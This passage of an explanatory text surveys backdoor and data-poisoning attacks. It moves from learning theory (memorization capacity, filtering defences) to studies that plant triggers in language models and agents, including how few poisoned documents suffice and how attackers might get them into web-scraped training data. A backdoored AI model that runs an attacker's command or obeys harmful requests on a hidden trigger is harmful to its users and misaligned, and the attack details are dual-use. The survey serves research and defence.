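The concept class must therefore contain a rule that is right on clean inputs and wrong on patched ones. Manoj and Blum use memorization capacity to measure how much room a class has for such rules. Let c be the correct rule, and take k disjoint sets of inputs. The class can memorize these sets on top of c if, for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, it contains a rule that gives those labels and still agrees with c on clean inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which the class can memorize some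 k sets in this way. It is never larger than the VC dimension, because one input from each set gives k points that the class can label in every possible way.

For backdoors, the capacity counts only sets that the adversary can reach with a patch function. Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor exists if this capacity is at least 1, and that no attack can meet their definition of a backdoor attack if it is zero. If the capacity is k, the adversary can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

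Linear classifiers are vulnerable when the clean data leaves some directions unused. Suppose each input has two attributes, and the second is always 0 in clean data. The first lies between 1 and 10 for positive inputs and between −10 and −1 for negative ones. The patch sets the second attribute to 1. Now consider the rule that predicts positive when

first attribute + 20 × second attribute

is above zero. It labels every clean input correctly, because the second term is 0. But a patched negative input scores at least −10 + 20 = 10, so the rule labels it positive.

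If the clean data varies in only s of n directions, the memorization capacity is at least n − s. For example, data with 1,000 columns that varies in 50 directions has room for at least 950 backdoors. The adversary doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a randomly chosen direction works with high probability if n is large enough compared with s and the clean inputs are some distance from the boundary.

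Linear classifiers can also be immune. Suppose the clean inputs cover a whole disc, and every rule in the class divides it with a straight line through the centre. Any line other than the correct one mislabels two opposite wedges of the disc, which contain clean inputs. A rule that mislabels patched inputs must therefore also mislabel clean ones with positive probability, so the capacity is zero. The same holds for any other convex shape that the clean distribution covers completely.

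But covering every possible input doesn't protect richer classes. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the correct rule switches between positive and negative twice, but the learner's class allows ten switches. The learner can use the eight spare switches to mislabel four single points. These points have probability zero, so the clean error doesn't change. The class is richer than the task requires, so the capacity is at least 4.

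### Why a fixed number of examples can be enough

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the attacker adds on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε poisoned examples, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the share of patched inputs on which the trigger may fail, and δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether. This number does not depend on how many clean examples there are. ERM finds a rule that fits all the training data, including the poisoned examples. These are a random sample of patched inputs, so the usual PAC bound applies to them separately.

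In the earlier example of present-or-absent rules with twenty attributes, this bound was about 500 examples for 5 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose one attribute, the trigger, never occurs in the clean data and has no effect on the correct label. The adversary takes 500 positive inputs, adds the trigger and labels them negative. The correct rule with the extra condition that the trigger is absent fits all the data, clean and poisoned, and it belongs to the class. With 95 per cent confidence, ERM will therefore learn a rule that labels at least 95 per cent of positive inputs negative when the trigger is added, whether there are 10,000 clean examples or 10 billion.

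If learning the trigger means mislabelling some clean inputs, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the amount of clean data. In the disc example, suppose the patch moves inputs to a spot just inside the correct boundary, and any line that mislabels this spot also mislabels at least 0.1 per cent of clean inputs. With 10,000 clean examples, such a line may mislabel only about 10 of them, so 100 poisoned examples are more than enough to make ERM choose it. With a million clean examples, it mislabels at least about 1,000, and 100 poisoned examples are too few. This attack falls outside Manoj and Blum's definition because it causes some clean error and stops working as the clean data grows.

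A fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough when the trigger never appears in clean data, but an adversary whose trigger does appear there needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. Rare words played a similar role in the SpamBayes attack, where a word's effect depended on the attacker's share of the messages containing it.

### Finding the poisoned examples

A learner that knows which patches are possible can look for a rule that labels every training example correctly under all of them. Adversarial training does this approximately for neural networks. If the training set contains many poisoned examples, no rule can do this well, because a rule that labels positive inputs positive under every patch will disagree with the poisoned examples, which are patched positive inputs labeled negative.

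Manoj and Blum use this contradiction to test the training set. Their learner finds the rule that makes the fewest training mistakes under the worst permitted patch, and rejects the training set if that rule still makes too many. Otherwise it uses the rule, which resists all the permitted triggers even if a few poisoned examples remain. In their trials on handwritten digits, the training error under the worst patch rose with the share of poisoned data.

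Manoj and Blum also proved that removing poisoned examples and learning a rule that resists triggers are nearly the same problem. When up to a third of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes enough of the poison lets the learner find a resistant rule using what remains. Conversely, a resistant rule helps to identify poisoned examples because it disagrees with their labels. This second result allows up to a sixth of the data to be poisoned and needs a learner that tolerates twice the share of poison being filtered, though Manoj and Blum regard the factor of two as a limitation of their proof.

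### A trigger or an ordinary feature?

These results assume that the learner knows which patches are possible and that none of them changes the correct label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) argue that defenders rarely know this about photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when it contained a hat.

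An attacker might not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball". They cite a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding antlers to other pictures makes models more likely to classify them as "deer".

A version of the two-point argument explains why this is a problem for any defence. Suppose that in one case, the cats in the original photographs often wear hats, and in another, an attacker added the hats. The training set could be the same in both cases. In the first, a hat is useful evidence and the defender should keep the pictures, while in the second, it is a backdoor. No algorithm can tell which case it is in from the training set alone, so every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions:

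| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can make them look alike |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape | A hat breaks such limits but still looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
| The features needed for accuracy are each more common than the attacker's examples | Many useful features are rare |

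Defences that divide the data and vote, and so provide certificates, rely on the last assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes a model's output on examples that have it. For example, another picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognize that breed, but another picture with grass in it makes little difference. To measure the strength of a simple trigger, they put a small red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those images' labels and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

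Their algorithm removes the examples that contain the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one. But clean data also has a strongest feature, so the defender still has to decide whether removing those examples would do more harm than good.

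### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Developers first pretrain language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune them on smaller sets of examples. Anyone can publish text on the web, so an adversary can try to get poisoned documents into the pretraining data. In earlier experiments, the adversary controlled a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1 per cent. A standard training set for a model with 13 billion parameters has 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens.

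Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

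The planted behaviour was harmless: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured it by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each training set:

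| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A safety threshold stated as a percentage would therefore be misleading. Suppose a developer limits poisoned text to 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. For the smallest model, this allows about 70 documents of the size used in the experiment, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the trigger. For the largest, it allows about 1,500, six times the number the attack needed.

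Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more when they were packed closely together, perhaps because it then made fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

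The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse. For a model with 8 billion parameters, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These results fit the theory, since the clean text almost never contains the trigger and the model can't learn from it to ignore the trigger. They are consistent with percentage floors such as η/(1 − η), which concern errors on clean inputs. The results describe ordinary training, not every possible learner. For classifiers, the certificates from dividing the data and voting can cover more poisoned examples as the data grows.

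The share of poisoned data does matter when an adversary wants to lower a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares ε of corrupted text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was not an integer and depended on model size and training length.

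This is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. Adding a small share ε of poison normally moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the parameters that are best for clean data, the loss is almost flat, so this shift raises it only in proportion to ε².

Halder and colleagues found a solvable model that gives other exponents. In this model, rare extreme examples carry useful information, so limiting their influence reduces the poison's influence but also loses some of that information. For the same kind of data, the exponent a can be 2/3 or 3/2, depending on how much data there is per parameter. Reducing the poison by a factor of 100 would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 22 or 1,000, respectively. They offer the link between this model and real language models only as a hypothesis.

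### What further training does to the backdoor

In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the attack had reached almost perfect success, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the reason. In another run, the model saw five batches of poisoned data, about 5,000 examples, near the end of a 143,000-batch schedule. The backdoor still worked some of the time after almost 1,000 further clean steps.

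Models are also fine-tuned before release, and Souly and colleagues report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not survive that stage. They caution that they used smaller models and a simpler process than another group, which had found backdoors more persistent.

The study covers what Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, calls "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, secretly sending out a user's data, and that the largest model in the study was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result makes attacks like data theft more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for them.

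### A more complex behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor had to survive this later training.

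The researchers tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. They compared a rare trigger, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, with one made of ordinary text that can already be on the victim's computer. The table gives the results when poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Model parameters | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
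|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. They did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so these tests wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. The attack's success depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. With the weaker of two designs, the attack on the largest model succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time when the ordinary trigger was used.

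A poison share of 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 of these documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the largest model and the rare trigger. In this series of runs, the attack succeeded on 20 per cent of prompts with 500,000 documents, 0.8 per cent with 50,000, and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. They ran each amount only once, and they attribute the higher rate with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to chance.

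The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents, but had a much weaker effect. The harder behaviour, the training after pretraining, or both may explain the difference, since Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack straight after pretraining. The experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for complex behaviours, because every model trained on the same amount of data.

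Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since attack success rose with model size in all their main comparisons. But their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they say confirming the trend at commercial scale would require far more computing power than they had.

### Why fine-tuning studies give different counts

Later fine-tuning experiments have produced very different counts. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in an agent with 4 billion parameters. An attempt counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied by a factor of four, a much narrower range than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

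*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91 per cent with only 90 poisoned examples. Its trigger was the length of the input, not any particular text.

Some studies still give percentages. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger began to work occasionally when 2.7 per cent of the data was poisoned, and worked about half the time at 3.5 per cent. The paper limits these figures to one small model, one data set and one length of training. Because there was only one data set, we can't tell whether the result depended on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

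Whether a backdoor can be planted can also depend on the training method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, an earlier attack on agents. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, failed to plant the backdoor, so the researchers retrained all of each model's parameters. With full retraining, lowering the share of poisoned data weakened the attack, more so on Qwen models than on Llama models.

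Even with the same model, clean data and number of poisoned examples, the result can depend on which examples the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found that success ranged from 3 to 80 per cent across three settings with an 8-billion-parameter model. Most experiments choose the poisoned examples at random, which can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker could look for a better set. The 250 documents found to be enough are therefore an upper bound on what an attacker needs for that behaviour, and a better set of 100 might succeed even though the 100 tested failed.

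Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a small poisoned set failed to plant a backdoor on its own but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example shows the planted behaviour, the data don't indicate whether it should depend on the trigger or on the task itself. Clean examples resolve this by showing the task without the behaviour. *SilentCall* likewise found that clean data kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. With too little of it, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect.

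### Getting the documents into the training data

An attacker who publishes poisoned text can't be sure that it will reach a model, because developers collect only some web pages and then filter them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million pages and describes targeting that many as feasible with automated posting.

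If the same estimate applied to the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker would need about 385 million pages. He might need fewer if he targeted sources that developers are more likely to include. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set.
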